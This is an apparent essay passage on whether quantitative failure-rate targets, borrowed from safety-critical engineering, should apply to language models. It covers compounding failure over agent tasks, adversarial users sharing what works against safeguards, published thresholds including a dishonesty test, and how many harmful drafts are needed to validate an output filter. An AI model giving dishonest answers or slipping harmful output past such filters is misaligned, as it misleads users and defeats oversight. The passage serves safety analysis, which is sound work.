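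AI agents perform long tasks in which a single query is one step. If the probability of failure is 10⁻⁶ per step, a task of 1,000 independent steps has about a one in 1,000 chance of containing a failure. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) notes that multiplying a safety bound over many turns weakens it exponentially. The weakened bound can still be too optimistic, because a conversation can become harmful even if each message looks acceptable. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) therefore proposes scoring the whole conversation. The natural trial for an agent is a complete task, as the natural trial for a train was an encounter.

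Some users also try to make the model fail, and they can share what works. An average failure rate over ordinary queries therefore gives no limit on how often they will succeed. A reactor's software doesn't face this problem when a coolant pipe breaks, because the break isn't chosen to exploit weaknesses in the software.

### Numerical targets published by late 2026

As of December 2026, no developer, regulator or standards body appears to have published a maximum rate of serious harm per query, per user or per hour for general-purpose language models. Some have published percentages for tests. China's national standard for generative AI services, Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), requires at least 90% of sampled output to contain none of 31 listed risks. That corresponds to an ε of 10%, which would allow 100 million bad answers among a billion,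 with all 31 risks counted equally. The standard took effect in November 2025, but ChinaTalk's *China's GenAI Content Security Standard* explains that it is recommended, not legally binding.

Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) reports that xAI's 2025 framework required its models to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted queries about biology and chemistry, and to give dishonest answers less than half the time on MASK, an honesty test. The blog post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* argues that meeting these thresholds is little evidence of safety. Neither test measures how often harm occurs in use.

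Other developers mostly set thresholds for what a model can do, such as giving substantial help with a cyberattack, and add safeguards when a model crosses them. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points out that these thresholds use capability as a proxy for risk instead of stating the likelihood and severity of harm. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one framework that defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but gives no acceptable probability for it. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports that companies also increasingly judge how much risk a model adds to a baseline, and that some use their competitors' models as that baseline.

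The law doesn't set a number either. According to *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), California's SB 53 requires developers to specify measurable thresholds for catastrophic risk, but there are no widely agreed criteria for when a risk becomes intolerable.

### Whether to import SIL-style numbers

The main argument for numerical targets is that outsiders can check them. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* favours thresholds that are testable and tied to measurable probabilities of harm. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) recommends that Anthropic replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones linked to risk. With a numerical target, developers would also have to state how much harm they accept at full query volume, which a description such as "very rare" leaves out.

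In its *Risk Management Framework* (2025), xAI argues against copying industries such as aerospace, because people use AI models in a large and growing range of ways that are hard to anticipate, and mostly in private. This is a good reason not to set a single number for everything a model does, but a weaker reason not to set targets for specific failures that a company can already count in its own traffic.

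A more basic objection is that the failure rates in IEC 61508 apply to a defined safety function, and a chatbot has no single function. It also has no single safe response, since refusing every query would make it useless.

A narrower option is to set a target for a safeguard, such as a separate filter that blocks harmful answers before users see them. Each harmful draft would then be a demand on the filter. If the model wrote 1,000 harmful drafts a day and the filter missed one in 1,000, an average of one a day would reach a user. Showing that the filter is this good takes only 2,995 harmful drafts without a miss. But if the model wrote one harmful draft per million queries, the developer would need about three billion queries to collect them, as many as for testing the whole system. Producing the drafts artificially, for example with an altered model like that of Angell and colleagues,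 would take far fewer queries, but those drafts might be easier for the filter to recognise than the ones that occur in service.
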